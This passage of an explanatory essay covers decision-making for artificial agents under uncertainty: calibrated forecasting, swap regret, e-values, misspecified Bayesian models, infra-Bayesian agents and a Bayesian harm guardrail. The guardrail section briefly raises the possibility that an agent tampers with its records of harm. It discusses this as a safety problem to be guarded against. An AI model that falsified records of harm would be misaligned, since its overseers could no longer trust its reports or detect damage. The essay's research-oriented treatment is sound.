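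Vovk also shows that the limit can't be much lower. When K is less than a fifth of N, the upper probability that the agent falls behind by at least √(KN) never drops below some fixed positive number. Over 10,000 days, √(KN) is 100 units for one-day forecasts and about 265 for seven-day forecasts.

The guarantee fails when forecasts extend to the end of the period. Suppose that on each of N days the agent guesses whether it will rain on the last day, and the true probability of rain is 40%. The agent guesses "dry" every time, as it should. If it rains, the agent loses 1 for every day, while a rival who always guessed "rain" loses nothing. The forecast probabilities were correct, but all N losses depended on one event. The theorem is therefore useful only when K is much smaller than N.

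### When the agent's actions change the outcomes

Vovk notes that his interpretation of the theorem assumes that the agent's actions affect neither Reality's moves nor Forecaster's. Covering concrete, for example, doesn't affect the rain, but many artificial agents don't satisfy this assumption.

Suppose a program decides each day whether to open a small shop. Staying closed costs 0.2. Opening costs 0.5 if nobody comes and nothing if customers do. The program forecasts that nobody will come, so it keeps the shop closed, and nobody comes. Because the forecast is right every day, Skeptic never makes any money betting against it. After 10,000 days the program has lost 2,000. A rival who wanted to open every day is calculated to have lost 5,000, because the record shows no customers. But if the shop had opened, customers would have come on 90% of days, and the rival would have lost only 500.

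The inequality still holds for such an agent, because it is arithmetic on the outcomes that occurred. Forecasts can also remain calibrated, because defensive forecasting allows for outcomes that respond to the forecasts. But the agent can no longer conclude that the rival's actions would have turned out worse.

One remedy is to have Forecaster give a separate forecast for each action and let Skeptic bet on the forecast for the action taken. This tests only actions that the agent sometimes takes, so the agent has to try the others occasionally. If the shop opens on a random 1% of days and the forecasts are right, it loses about 30 units over 10,000 days. If the forecasts are wrong, the arrival of the first customers will refute them. Random trials are riskier when an untried action could do serious damage, and they don't reveal effects that appear only when the agent changes its behaviour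 permanently.

### Protection from swap regret

Under Vovk's theorem, Skeptic may get rich. A forecaster can guarantee long-run calibration whatever happens. Calibration limits *swap regret*, which is how much less the agent would have lost if, every time it chose a certain action, it had taken some other action instead.

Suppose the program covers the concrete on 1,000 days, at a total cost of 20,000, and its forecasts for those days average a 30% chance of rain. If it rained on 300 of those days, leaving the concrete bare would have cost 30,000, so the swap regret is zero. If it rained on only 150, leaving it bare would have cost 15,000, so the swap regret is 5,000. The program covers the concrete only when its forecast is above 20%, so leaving it bare could have cost less only if it rained less often than forecast on those days. Each rainy day fewer than forecast adds at most 100 to the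 regret.

*Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) credits Foster and Vohra with the general result in 1997. According to *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026), the converse also holds, so forecasts are perfectly calibrated exactly when taking the best action according to them leaves no swap regret in any decision. Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu therefore proposed measuring miscalibration by the largest swap regret it can cause in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1.

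An engineer who knows which decisions people will make can use a weaker condition. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) proves that it is enough for forecast errors to balance among the cases that lead to the same action. For the concrete, the errors have to balance within two groups of days, those with forecasts above 20% and the rest.

A forecaster can also achieve this protection faster than calibration. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) reports that Hu and Wu found a way to forecast yes-or-no events that keeps everyone's swap regret to about √T after T forecasts, apart from logarithmic factors. No forecaster can guarantee a total calibration error that low when each forecast value counts separately. The two results are compatible because many forecast errors don't affect decisions. For example, a program that forecasts 29% instead of 31%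 still covers the concrete.

Forecasting many outcomes at once is much harder. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026) considers guarantees that don't depend on how many actions people can choose from. Any such guarantee of the form T^(1−δ), where T is the number of forecasts and δ is the same for every number of outcomes, would lead to a breakthrough in calibration. The best known exponent for calibration approaches 1 as the number of outcomes grows, which means the average error per forecast falls very slowly.

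Low swap regret is also a weak standard. The program that always forecasts 30% has no swap regret where it rains on 30% of days, although the rival with the barometer pays 75,000 less. The closed shop has no swap regret either, because the calculation uses the outcomes that occurred. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) proves a similar bound for an agent that responds to a principal, a player who commits to a strategy first in each round. The agent's calibration error limits its regret against the strategies the principal actually played, but a principal who is learning from the agent's responses might have played other strategies if the agent had behaved differently.

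### Choosing the action after seeing the evidence

An agent can also act directly on an e-value, without a forecast. A conventional test fixes its permitted error rate in advance, say 5%, and then either rejects the hypothesis or does not. People often want to do more when the evidence is stronger. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2022) gives the example of officials who test whether a vaccine works and can then vaccinate people over 60, people over 40, or everyone. They want the expected loss to be at most 1 if the vaccine is ineffective.

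The table shows what happens when the vaccine is ineffective and a decision-maker takes the most drastic measure for which the p-value times the loss is at most 1.

| Measure | Loss if ineffective | p-value needed | Chance of choosing it | Share of expected loss | e-value needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 95% | 0 | – |
| Over 60 | 20 | 0.05 | 4% | 0.8 | 20 |
| Over 40 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.8 | 100 |
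| Everyone | 500 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 1.0 | 500 |

The expected loss is 2.6, not 1. Each further measure with five times the loss of the one before would add another 0.8, so the total has no upper limit.

Grünwald's rule is to take the most drastic measure whose loss is no greater than the e-value. If the vaccine is ineffective, the e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected loss is also at most 1. This holds however many measures there are, and even if the officials list the measures after seeing the data, as long as they chose the e-value beforehand. The limit on expected loss must also be independent of the data. Grünwald suggests setting it to the loss from doing nothing when one should have acted.

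He also proves that nobody who wants this guarantee can do better without e-values. A rule is *admissible* if it keeps the limit and no other rule that keeps it is always at least as bold and sometimes bolder. Every admissible rule amounts to choosing an e-value and going as far as it permits. How far that is depends on the e-value. An all-or-nothing bet that pays 20 when the p-value is at most 0.05 never permits more than vaccinating people over 60. A likelihood ratio can permit all three measures, but it must reach 20 before it permits even the mildest.

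### A posterior made of e-values

A Bayesian posterior can serve any decision, including one that nobody had thought of when the data arrived. Grünwald (2023), in *The E-Posterior*, offers a substitute that does the same with e-values. For each possible value θ of the unknown quantity, the statistician chooses an e-value S(θ) against it. The *e-posterior* of θ is 1/S(θ), and the risk bound for an action is the largest value, over all θ, of

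(loss of the action if θ is true) / S(θ).

The agent takes the action with the lowest bound.

In the building-site example from the discussion of Wald's theorem, bare concrete costs an average of 50 in a wet place and 10 in a dry one, and the old record is "wet" for 70% of wet places and 20% of dry ones. The e-value for each place is the record's average probability under some prior, divided by its probability in that place. With a prior of 50%, a "wet" record has an average probability of 0.45. The e-posterior of the wet place is the reciprocal of its e-value, 0.7/0.45 = 1.56, and the bound for covering is 20 × 1.56 = 31.1.

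| Prior for a wet place | Record | E-posterior action | Its bound | Bayesian action | Cost the Bayesian expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Wet | Cover | 31.1 | Cover | 20 |
| 50% | Dry | Leave bare | 27.3 | Cover | 20 |
| 1% | Wet | Cover | 68.3 | Leave bare | 11.4 |
| 1% | Dry | Leave bare | 18.9 | Leave bare | 10.2 |

Suppose the prior probability that the place is wet is 1%, and it is in fact wet. The Bayesian never covers the concrete and loses 50 a day, although it expected to lose only 10 or 11. The agent that uses the e-posterior covers the concrete after a "wet" record and loses 29 a day on average. In a dry place, the same caution makes it lose 12 a day instead of 10.

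Grünwald proved that the cost divided by the bound averages at most 1, whichever place is the true one and whichever prior went into the e-values. With a bad prior, in his words, the bounds "get loose rather than wrong". In the wet place, the ratio is 20/68.3 = 0.29 after a "wet" record, which has a 70% chance, and 50/18.9 = 2.65 after a "dry" one, which has a 30% chance, so the average is exactly 1. The guarantee holds only on average over possible records, and after a "dry" record in the wet place, the cost is far above the bound.

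This weakness limits how the agent can use a low bound. Suppose the contractor may enlarge the job after seeing the record, and the agent wants an expected loss of at most 1,000. The agent can agree beforehand that the size of the job multiplied by the bound will never exceed 1,000, which allows a job 14.6 times the usual size after a "wet" record and 53 times after a "dry" one. A Bayesian could decide about each job as it came up, without having agreed what would happen after the other record. The Bayesian can therefore accept offers that Grünwald's agent has to refuse, and will be right to accept them if the prior is sound.

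A Bayesian's actual loss can exceed the expected loss by any amount. Grünwald considers someone who estimates an average from n measurements, using a standard prior that treats all values alike, where the loss is n times the squared error. The Bayesian expects to lose 1 whatever n is. But someone who knows the true average can stop the measurements once the estimate is at least three standard errors off, which is certain to happen eventually. The actual loss is then at least 9, or at least 100 if the threshold is ten standard errors. The e-posterior rules out such a gap, provided the e-values come from an e-process.

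In ordinary problems, the protection can require only a modest increase in the bound. When the number of measurements is known in advance and the stakes don't change, Grünwald's best bound for estimating such an average is 1.45 times the usual one. But he has no general method for choosing the e-values, and he assumes throughout that the statistical model is correct.

### Axioms for validity

A critic might ask why the right limit for an error rate chosen after seeing the data is one on expected loss. Koning (2026), in *Axioms for validity*, derives it from three requirements:

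- Whether a procedure is valid depends only on how often it reports each decision when the hypothesis is true.
- At a fixed error rate, validity means what it has always meant.
- Choosing at random, without looking at the data, among valid procedures gives a valid procedure, and choosing among invalid ones gives an invalid one.

Suppose a procedure falsely rejects the hypothesis at the 5% level with probability x and at the 1% level with probability y. Koning proves that under these requirements the procedure is valid exactly when x/0.05 + y/0.01 is at most 1. If x is 2.5% and y is 0.5%, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the procedure is just valid. Rejecting at the 1% level when the p-value is below 0.01, and at the 5% level when it is between 0.01 and 0.05, is invalid because the total is 0.8 + 1 = 1.8.

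P-values violate the last requirement. In Koning's example, one p-value falls below 0.01 with a probability of 2%, and another falls below 0.05 with a probability of 8%, so both are invalid. Yet choosing between them by coin toss gives a valid p-value. Koning concludes that the choice between p-values and e-values depends on whether one accepts this. A defender of p-values can accept it, so the axioms show where the two sides disagree but don't settle which is right.

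Koning then extends the result to decisions of any kind. He drops conventional error rates and requires instead that mixing in another procedure with an arbitrarily small probability can't make an invalid procedure valid. Validity then always means that the expected value of some non-negative loss is at most 1, and the loss of any valid procedure is an e-value.

### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians can object that a limit on harm doesn't identify the best action. An official who never vaccinates anyone stays within every limit in the table. Going as far as the e-value permits can also be a mistake. Suppose only one candidate vaccine in about a thousand works, and the data give a likelihood ratio of 120 in favour of this one. Grünwald's rule permits vaccinating everyone over 40. But the vaccine still has an 89% chance of being ineffective, so the expected loss is 89, and vaccinating this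 group is worthwhile only if a working vaccine would bring a benefit of more than about 830. The rule, like a monitor's limit on false alarms, doesn't depend on how rare the real cases are.

Koning's reply is that one can choose the best action within the limit, given a measure of benefit and a distribution for the data if the hypothesis is false. Suppose an ineffective vaccine gives a strong result 1% of the time and a moderate one 3% of the time, while an effective vaccine gives each 40% of the time. Two plans keep the expected loss at or below 1:

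| Plan | Expected loss if ineffective | Expected benefit if effective |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate over 60 after either result | 0.8 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 |
| Vaccinate over 40 after a strong result only | 1.0 | 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 |

If vaccinating people over 60 brings a benefit of 5 and vaccinating people over 40 brings 8, the first plan is better. If the second plan's benefit were 12, it would be better, with an expected benefit of 4.8. Koning proves that you can always find the best valid decision rule by finding the e-value with the highest expected benefit and then taking the best action it permits.

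This answers the objection that e-values give no guidance, but it brings back much of what a Bayesian would assume. The difference from a Bayesian approach is that the limit on harm holds even if those assumptions are wrong. Officials who overestimate how often an effective vaccine gives strong results, for example, will choose a worse plan but still stay within the limit. A Bayesian with a trustworthy prior doesn't need this protection and would miss opportunities by adopting it. The protection is more useful for an artificial agent whose designers chose the prior for convenience.

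How much more is an empirical question. A useful trial would give three agents the same data and the same decisions. One would minimise expected loss under a Bayesian posterior, another would minimise it under calibrated forecasts based on the same information, and the third would choose the best action within a limit set by e-values. The stakes would sometimes change after the data arrived, and people other than the designers would choose some of the problems. In problems where actions affect outcomes, each agent would choose a small share of its actions at random, so that the comparison would not depend on guesses about what untried actions would have done. If the Bayesian agent had the lowest total loss and rarely lost much more than it expected, designers could do without the e-value limits. If it kept losing several times what it expected when the stakes rose, designers would have good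 reason to use e-values to cap what an agent may risk, and a prior only to choose among the actions below the cap.

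## How should an agent decide when all its models are wrong?

E-values can limit an agent's losses when its prior is bad, but Grünwald's guarantees still assume that one of the agent's models is true. This is rarely the case outside games and simulations. An agent whose models are all wrong can act on the one that fits best, learn more slowly from its data, or choose the action with the least bad worst case.

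### The nearest model

As data accumulate, a Bayesian posterior usually settles on the model nearest to the truth in *relative entropy*, the average extra log loss from forecasting with the model instead of the true probabilities. Suppose it rains on 15% of days, and the program has only two models, one giving rain a 1% chance and the other 30%. Their relative entropies are 0.277 and 0.061, so the odds in favour of the 30% model grow by a factor of about 1.24 a day and reach a million after about 64 days.

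The program then forecasts 30% and covers the concrete every day, at a cost of 20. A program that used the 1% model would leave it bare, at an average cost of 15. The 1% model scores worse because log loss heavily penalises a forecast that gives almost no probability to rain that does fall. The costs on the building site include no such penalty, so the nearest model leads to the worse decision.

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2025) shows that when an agent acts as it learns, its posterior approaches, exponentially fast, the set of models nearest the truth. If that set contains several models, the posterior need not concentrate on any one of them.

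### A regression that goes wrong

Even when the nearest model is also the best one for the task, a Bayesian can take a very long time to find it. Grünwald and van Ommen demonstrated this with ordinary linear regression in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; shorter journal version 2017).

They generated data in which an outcome depends on the first four of fifty measured quantities, plus random noise. For each data point they tossed a fair coin, and if it landed heads they instead used a point at which all the quantities and the outcome were exactly zero. The Bayesian program averaged over linear models that use the first 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 50 quantities. All these models are wrong because they assume that the noise has the same size everywhere. The model with four quantities nevertheless contains the distribution nearest to the true one, which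 also has the lowest expected squared error.

Standard Bayesian inference did very well without the points at zero. When they were included, its posterior moved to models with too many quantities, its squared errors were large, and it underestimated those errors. It recovered only with very large samples, and took much longer with a hundred quantities than with fifty.

The points at zero lie exactly on the right line, so a single model with constant noise overstates the noise there and understates it elsewhere. A mixture of many complicated models avoids this, because their predictions agree at zero and differ elsewhere. The mixture can therefore have a lower log loss than the best single model, and the Bayesian guarantee on log loss still holds. But the complicated models are worse than that single model at predicting the average outcome. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that standard Bayes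 is fine for someone who cares about log loss. They call their example "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way.

### Learning more slowly

Their repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η, the *learning rate*, before multiplying it by the prior. With η = 1 this is ordinary conditioning, and with η = 0 the program never learns. With a learning rate of 0.5, a wet day that would normally double the odds in favour of one model multiplies them by only 1.41.

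SafeBayes chooses the learning rate by trying 25 values between 1 and 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and, at each point, calculates the models' individual log losses, averaged over the current posterior. It then picks the rate with the lowest total. The log loss of the mixture would not reveal the problem, because disagreement among the models improves it. Averaging the individual losses penalizes that disagreement. In the experiments, SafeBayes was nearly as good as standard Bayes when the model was right and far better when it was wrong. It needed about twice as many data points when the model was wrong as when it was right, as expected when half of the points carry little information.

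A lower rate doesn't help the program that has only the 1% and 30% models. With η = 0.5, the odds take about 128 days to reach a million instead of 64, but the program still ends up covering the concrete every day.

A single rate also can't generally give all parameters the right uncertainty, as *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) explains. Suppose wet and dry spells always last five days, but the program treats the days as independent. A year then contains 73 independent observations of rain instead of 365, and a rate of 1/5 would give a sensible margin of error for the frequency of rain. But if the same model also estimates a thermometer's error from readings that are independent, that rate makes the estimate's margin of error more than twice as wide as it should be.

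Researchers also disagree about how to find the learning rate. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that, in the standard Gaussian linear model, a recent proposal to choose the rate by comparing the data with the model's predictions can't distinguish one rate from another. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) reports the related result that, for any bounded rate, the predictions approach those of the single best-fitting model as samples grow. In possibility theory, where degrees of plausibility replace probabilities, Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026) find in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* that choosing the rate to maximise the evidence gives the lowest value allowed; as they put it, "one cannot learn how well one knows something".

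McLatchie and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, change the goal of updating rather than its rate. Their posterior chooses weights so that the models' weighted average predicts well. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and the program's two models give rain a 20% and a 40% chance. The ordinary posterior settles on the 40% model, which is nearer to the truth in relative entropy. A predictively oriented posterior keeps half its weight on each model and forecasts 30%. When one of the models is true, it settles on that model. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, make such posteriors easier to compute. If it rains on 70% of days, though, the forecast will still be far off, because no average of 20% and 40% exceeds 40%.

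### A Bayesian bound on harm

An agent that might do serious damage needs more than good average predictions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it too high a chance of causing harm. The theories are compared to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If the estimates are averaged, the other members may outvote that one, so the guardrail uses the highest estimate, which is never lower than the right member's.

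The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose four theories have weights of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, and put an action's chance of harm at 0.1%, 0.1%, 10% and 50% respectively. With α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps the first three, so its bound is 10%, the highest chance of harm among them. If the limit is 5%, the guardrail rejects the action, while a Bayesian who uses the posterior average of 1.9% accepts it.

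In the proof, a Skeptic bets against each theory according to the agent's whole mixture. His capital is the probability that the mixture gave to the data divided by the probability that the theory gave to them, which equals the theory's prior weight divided by its posterior weight. By Ville's inequality, his capital against the true theory has at most a chance δ of ever reaching 1/δ. So if the true theory has prior weight w, its posterior weight always stays above δw with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, and α is less than δw, the guardrail never drops the true theory and the true chance of harm never exceeds the bound.

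The guarantee can require great caution. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated machine with ten levers, which explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold. The agent had up to 1,024 theories with equal prior weights, so a guarantee at the 95% level needs an α below 0.00005. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented explosions but earned little reward. Explosions were frequent with α close to 1, because the guardrail rarely rejected anything. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

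The bound also requires a grain of truth, meaning that at least one theory on the agent's list is true. Otherwise, the posterior may concentrate on whichever theory best predicts ordinary observations, and that theory may be wrong about rare accidents. A related problem arises when the agent could tamper with the records of harm. The theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" make identical predictions until the first tampering, so the data before then can't distinguish them. A small enough α keeps both theories under consideration, and an agent that treats tampering as harmful can then avoid the first instance.

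One open problem that Bengio and colleagues list is how to derive such bounds from theories that explain only part of the data. *Infra-Bayesianism* starts from such theories.

### Beliefs without a single prior

The case for leaving some probabilities unspecified goes back to an example by Daniel Ellsberg, which *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) uses to introduce the subject. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No single prior fits both choices, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. The choices also violate Savage's axiom P2, under which the result of drawing a yellow ball should not affect either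 choice, since it is the same for both bets in each pair.

A credal set explains the choices. If the set contains every possible mix of black and yellow, a bet on red has a 1/3 chance of winning, while a bet on black may have none. A bet on "black or yellow" has a 2/3 chance, while a bet on "red or yellow" may have only a 1/3 chance. In both cases people choose the bet with the better worst case. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule in 1989 from a weakened version of Savage's axioms.

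Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, gives another argument against relying on a precise posterior. By the *false confidence theorem*, any posterior with a smooth density will often give high probability to some false hypothesis. Suppose the true frequency of rain is exactly 30%, and a program has seen 30 wet days in 100. A smooth posterior will give a probability of about 99.8% to the false claim that the frequency differs from 30% by more than 0.01 percentage points. Martin argues that the problem also affects more natural hypotheses than ones about so narrow a range.

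The worst-case rule can lead an agent to abandon its plan when it learns something. Suppose an agent receives a prize of 1 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the agent is told so and then bets on red or black for the same prize. Before the draw, planning to bet on black is best, because it guarantees a 2/3 chance of the prize, while planning to bet on red guarantees only 1/3. But after learning that the ball isn't yellow, an agent that conditions each distribution in its set will switch to red.

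Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by carrying forward the value of the branches that the observation ruled out. It replaces each probability distribution with a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a distribution, λ a scale and b a sum already earned. The value of a payoff f is

λE_μ[f] + b,

and the agent chooses the policy for which the lowest such value in its set is highest. After an observation, it keeps the part of λμ that agrees with the observation, without rescaling each distribution separately, and adds to b the expected payoff in the branches that are now impossible. It then rescales the whole set at once. The table shows the value of each bet after the agent hears that the ball isn't yellow.

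| Black balls in the urn | Red, by conditioning | Black, by conditioning | Red, infra-Bayesian | Black, infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Worst case | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If the urn has no black balls, then 60 balls are yellow, and the agent credits both bets with the 2/3 that it expected from yellow. It therefore keeps to its plan. A critic may object that money the agent can no longer win should not affect its choice. The defence is that an agent that ignores this money will abandon its plan, so before the draw it could guarantee itself only 1/3 instead of 2/3.

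*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working agent of this kind for simple repeated choices. With a single distribution in its set, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian in four test problems. The paper also tests it on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent won't take the 1 dollar in an open box. The agent evaluates whole policies, including their effect on the prediction, and it left the dollar whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is the best policy. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so this experiment didn't test its caution.

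### What the worst-case agent can learn

An infra-Bayesian agent can consider many credal sets and learn which of them hold. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but only a set of probabilities can describe the people around it, who may react to what it did earlier. As in Kosoy's work on incomplete models, the robot's description of its surroundings must be true but can be incomplete.

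*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced a measure of regret that compares the agent's reward with what the agent could have guaranteed itself had it known the true credal set. Suppose the true model guarantees only that one option yields at least 0.3 on average and another at least 0.4. An agent that always earns 0.4 then has no regret, even if the first option actually yields 0.7. This is a weak standard, but the designer can strengthen it by adding narrower models. If the agent also has a model in which the first option yields at least 0.7 on average, and that model is true, low regret requires the agent to eventually earn about 0.7.

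Appel and Kosoy prove that, in two important classes of problems, an agent can keep its total regret over T rounds from growing faster than about √T. Their method estimates the credal sets with an algorithm that imitates a prediction market, much like the traders inside a logical inductor, but it isn't computationally efficient. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient method with the same rate for problems where rewards are linear and each model consists of linear equations for the average outcome. For instance, a model might fix the sum of two quantities and let an opponent decide how to divide it.

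In a simpler version of their method, the agent plays the same option for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the set of averages it currently considers possible, it enlarges the set and then chooses the option with the best worst case under the new set. When the number of rounds T is a million, blocks of 10,000 keep the regret to about T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic and other factors. Kosoy and Pathak prove that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for them unless P = NP.

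These results still require the true credal set to be on the list. Formenti separates *ambiguity*, in which the truth lies somewhere in the agent's set, from misspecification, in which it lies outside. The worst-case rule deals with the first. For the second, economists have proposed letting the agent consider every distribution, with a penalty for those far from its model. Suppose the program forecasts a 15% chance of rain, and the penalty is 100 times the relative entropy. The program then looks for the probability p that maximises

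100p − 100 × (relative entropy of p from 0.15).

The answer is p = 0.32, which puts the cost of leaving the concrete bare at 22.9, so the program covers it. If the penalty is ten times as large, the cost falls to 15.7 and the program leaves the concrete bare. The method doesn't require any model on the list to be true, but the decision depends on a penalty that the data don't determine and somebody has to choose.

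### The trap bandit

Another experiment by Aryal and colleagues gives the clearest comparison between a Bayesian and a worst-case agent. An agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, which yield 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Those are the only payoffs in a safe world, but in a risky world the 0.7 lever sometimes loses 1,000. The reported figures fit runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of this loss each time the agent pulls the 0.7 lever in the risky world, so each such pull adds 9.6 to expected regret.

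Both agents have the same prior about which lever is better. The Bayesian agent also has a prior probability that the world is risky, and it always takes the action with the highest expected reward. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to whether the world is risky.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
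| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disasters of the badly informed Bayesian without anybody having to guess how common risky worlds are. But it did very poorly in safe worlds, where its median regret of 39.6 corresponds to pulling the worse lever 99 times out of 100.

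The result depends heavily on the choice of priors. Once a Bayesian has worked out which lever is better, it expects 0.7 − 10q from that lever, where q is the probability that the world is risky, and 0.3 from the other. It therefore avoids the better lever whenever q is above 4%. A Bayesian with a prior of 50% would have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent, and would have given up nearly as much reward in safe worlds. The experiment shows the danger of being almost certain that the world is safe when it isn't, and a designer can also avoid that danger with a less confident prior.

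In another test, one lever paid off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent chose the second lever, which has at least a 0.4 probability of paying off. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some of these priors favour the first lever. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the ranges would also have chosen the second lever.

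Whether caution is worthwhile depends on how common traps are. If we treat the medians in the table as rough averages, the cautious agent loses 600 less than the Bayesian with a 1% prior in a risky world, and 39.2 more in a safe one. It therefore does better on average if more than about 6% of worlds are risky. A designer who knows that percentage could use it as a prior. A designer who doesn't know it, and who can't accept even one disaster, has a reason to choose the worst-case agent.

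### Choosing for the worst model not yet refuted

The agent can use betting tests to relax this caution as evidence comes in. It builds a confidence sequence by dropping each model once the Skeptic who bets against it has 1/α units, and chooses the action with the best worst case over the remaining models. If one of the models is true, then with probability at least 1 − α, no action the agent takes has an expected loss above the worst case it calculated for that action.

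Suppose the program's models include every fixed daily chance of rain, and it drops a model once the capital of that model's Skeptic reaches 20. Each Skeptic spreads his money evenly over all chances from 0 to 1. After 10 wet days in 100, the highest surviving chance is about 22.8%. The worst-case cost of leaving the concrete bare is 22.8, so the program keeps covering it at a cost of 20. After 20 wet days in 200, the highest surviving chance is 18.8%, and the program leaves the concrete bare. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would have stopped covering it much earlier.

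The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues comes close to this method, but their Skeptic bets according to the agent's own mixture, so he can never refute every model. The prior and posterior weights both add up to 1, so at least one model's weight has not fallen, and Skeptic has made no money against that model. A Skeptic who also bets on chances outside the agent's list can refute every model on it. If it rains on 21 of 30 days, a Skeptic who spreads his money evenly over all possible chances of rain turns 1 unit into about 51 against the 40% model and far more against the 20% model, so an agent with only these two models would have none left.

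An empty list shows that all the agent's models are wrong, which a posterior can't show by itself. The agent then needs a fallback. It could use a wider credal set, hand the decision to a person, or take an action whose cost is known whatever happens, such as covering the concrete. Even an outside Skeptic can't detect some errors, because he can refute a model only through observations that have occurred. A model that is wrong about an untried action or a disaster that has never happened may therefore survive indefinitely.

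Two published agents choose among models that have not been refuted. The agent in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) starts with a finite list of possible environments, drops any that become too improbable compared with the most probable one, and acts on the most favourable one left. If one of the N environments is true and the threshold for dropping is z, the agent's performance eventually comes as close as desired to the best possible with probability at least 1 − z(N − 1). For eleven environments and z = 0.005, this bound is 95%.

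*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes the opposite kind of agent. With its pessimism set to 95%, the agent considers the most probable models that together have 95% of the posterior weight, and maximises its expected reward under the worst of them. Because the agent would rarely explore on its own, it sometimes lets a human mentor act. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. If it is pessimistic enough, it is also very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. Both guarantees require the true environment to be among the agent's models.

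An optimist quickly finds out which favourable models are false, but in the trap bandit it would find out by pulling the trapped lever. A pessimist avoids the lever, so it never learns that the world is safe, even if it is. Kosoy and Pathak's agent assumes the worst within each credal set but is optimistic about which set is true. This lets it learn, but its regret bound allows for mistakes. That is acceptable when the agent can recover from each mistake. When it can't, it needs evidence from a source other than its own trials, such as a mentor or a simulation.

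Dropping a model can also be too abrupt. A model counts fully when Skeptic's capital against it is 19 units and not at all when it reaches 20, even if the model predicts a catastrophe. Grünwald's e-posterior reduces a model's influence gradually, by dividing the loss under each model by Skeptic's capital against it. *Certified Decisions* (2025) shows that an agent that acts only when a loss bound of this kind is at most C has an expected loss of at most 2C.

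An agent can also include the chance of error in its decision. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) does this for a set of outcomes that contains the true one with probability at least 95%. If an action's loss is at most 10 inside the set but can reach 1,000 outside it, its worst expected loss is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 59.5. An action whose loss never exceeds 40 is then the better choice, although an agent that considered only the outcomes inside the set would have chosen the first.

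The existing experiments can't settle which agent to use, because the people who built the agents also chose the environments and the priors. In a fair contest, one team would build environments outside every agent's list of models, some of them with traps, and other teams would submit a Bayesian agent, one with a learning rate, an infra-Bayesian agent and one that drops refuted models. The teams would fix their priors, credal sets and thresholds before seeing any environment, and the organisers would vary the share of traps from well below 6% to well above it. If a Bayesian with a broad prior had the lowest average loss and no more disasters than the others, designers wouldn't need credal sets. If that agent had more disasters than the others, the contest would have shown a benefit of worst-case choice that the trap bandit did not. The organisers should also record how often an outside Skeptic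 refuted every model before the first disaster, because an agent can fall back on a safe action only if the warning comes in time.
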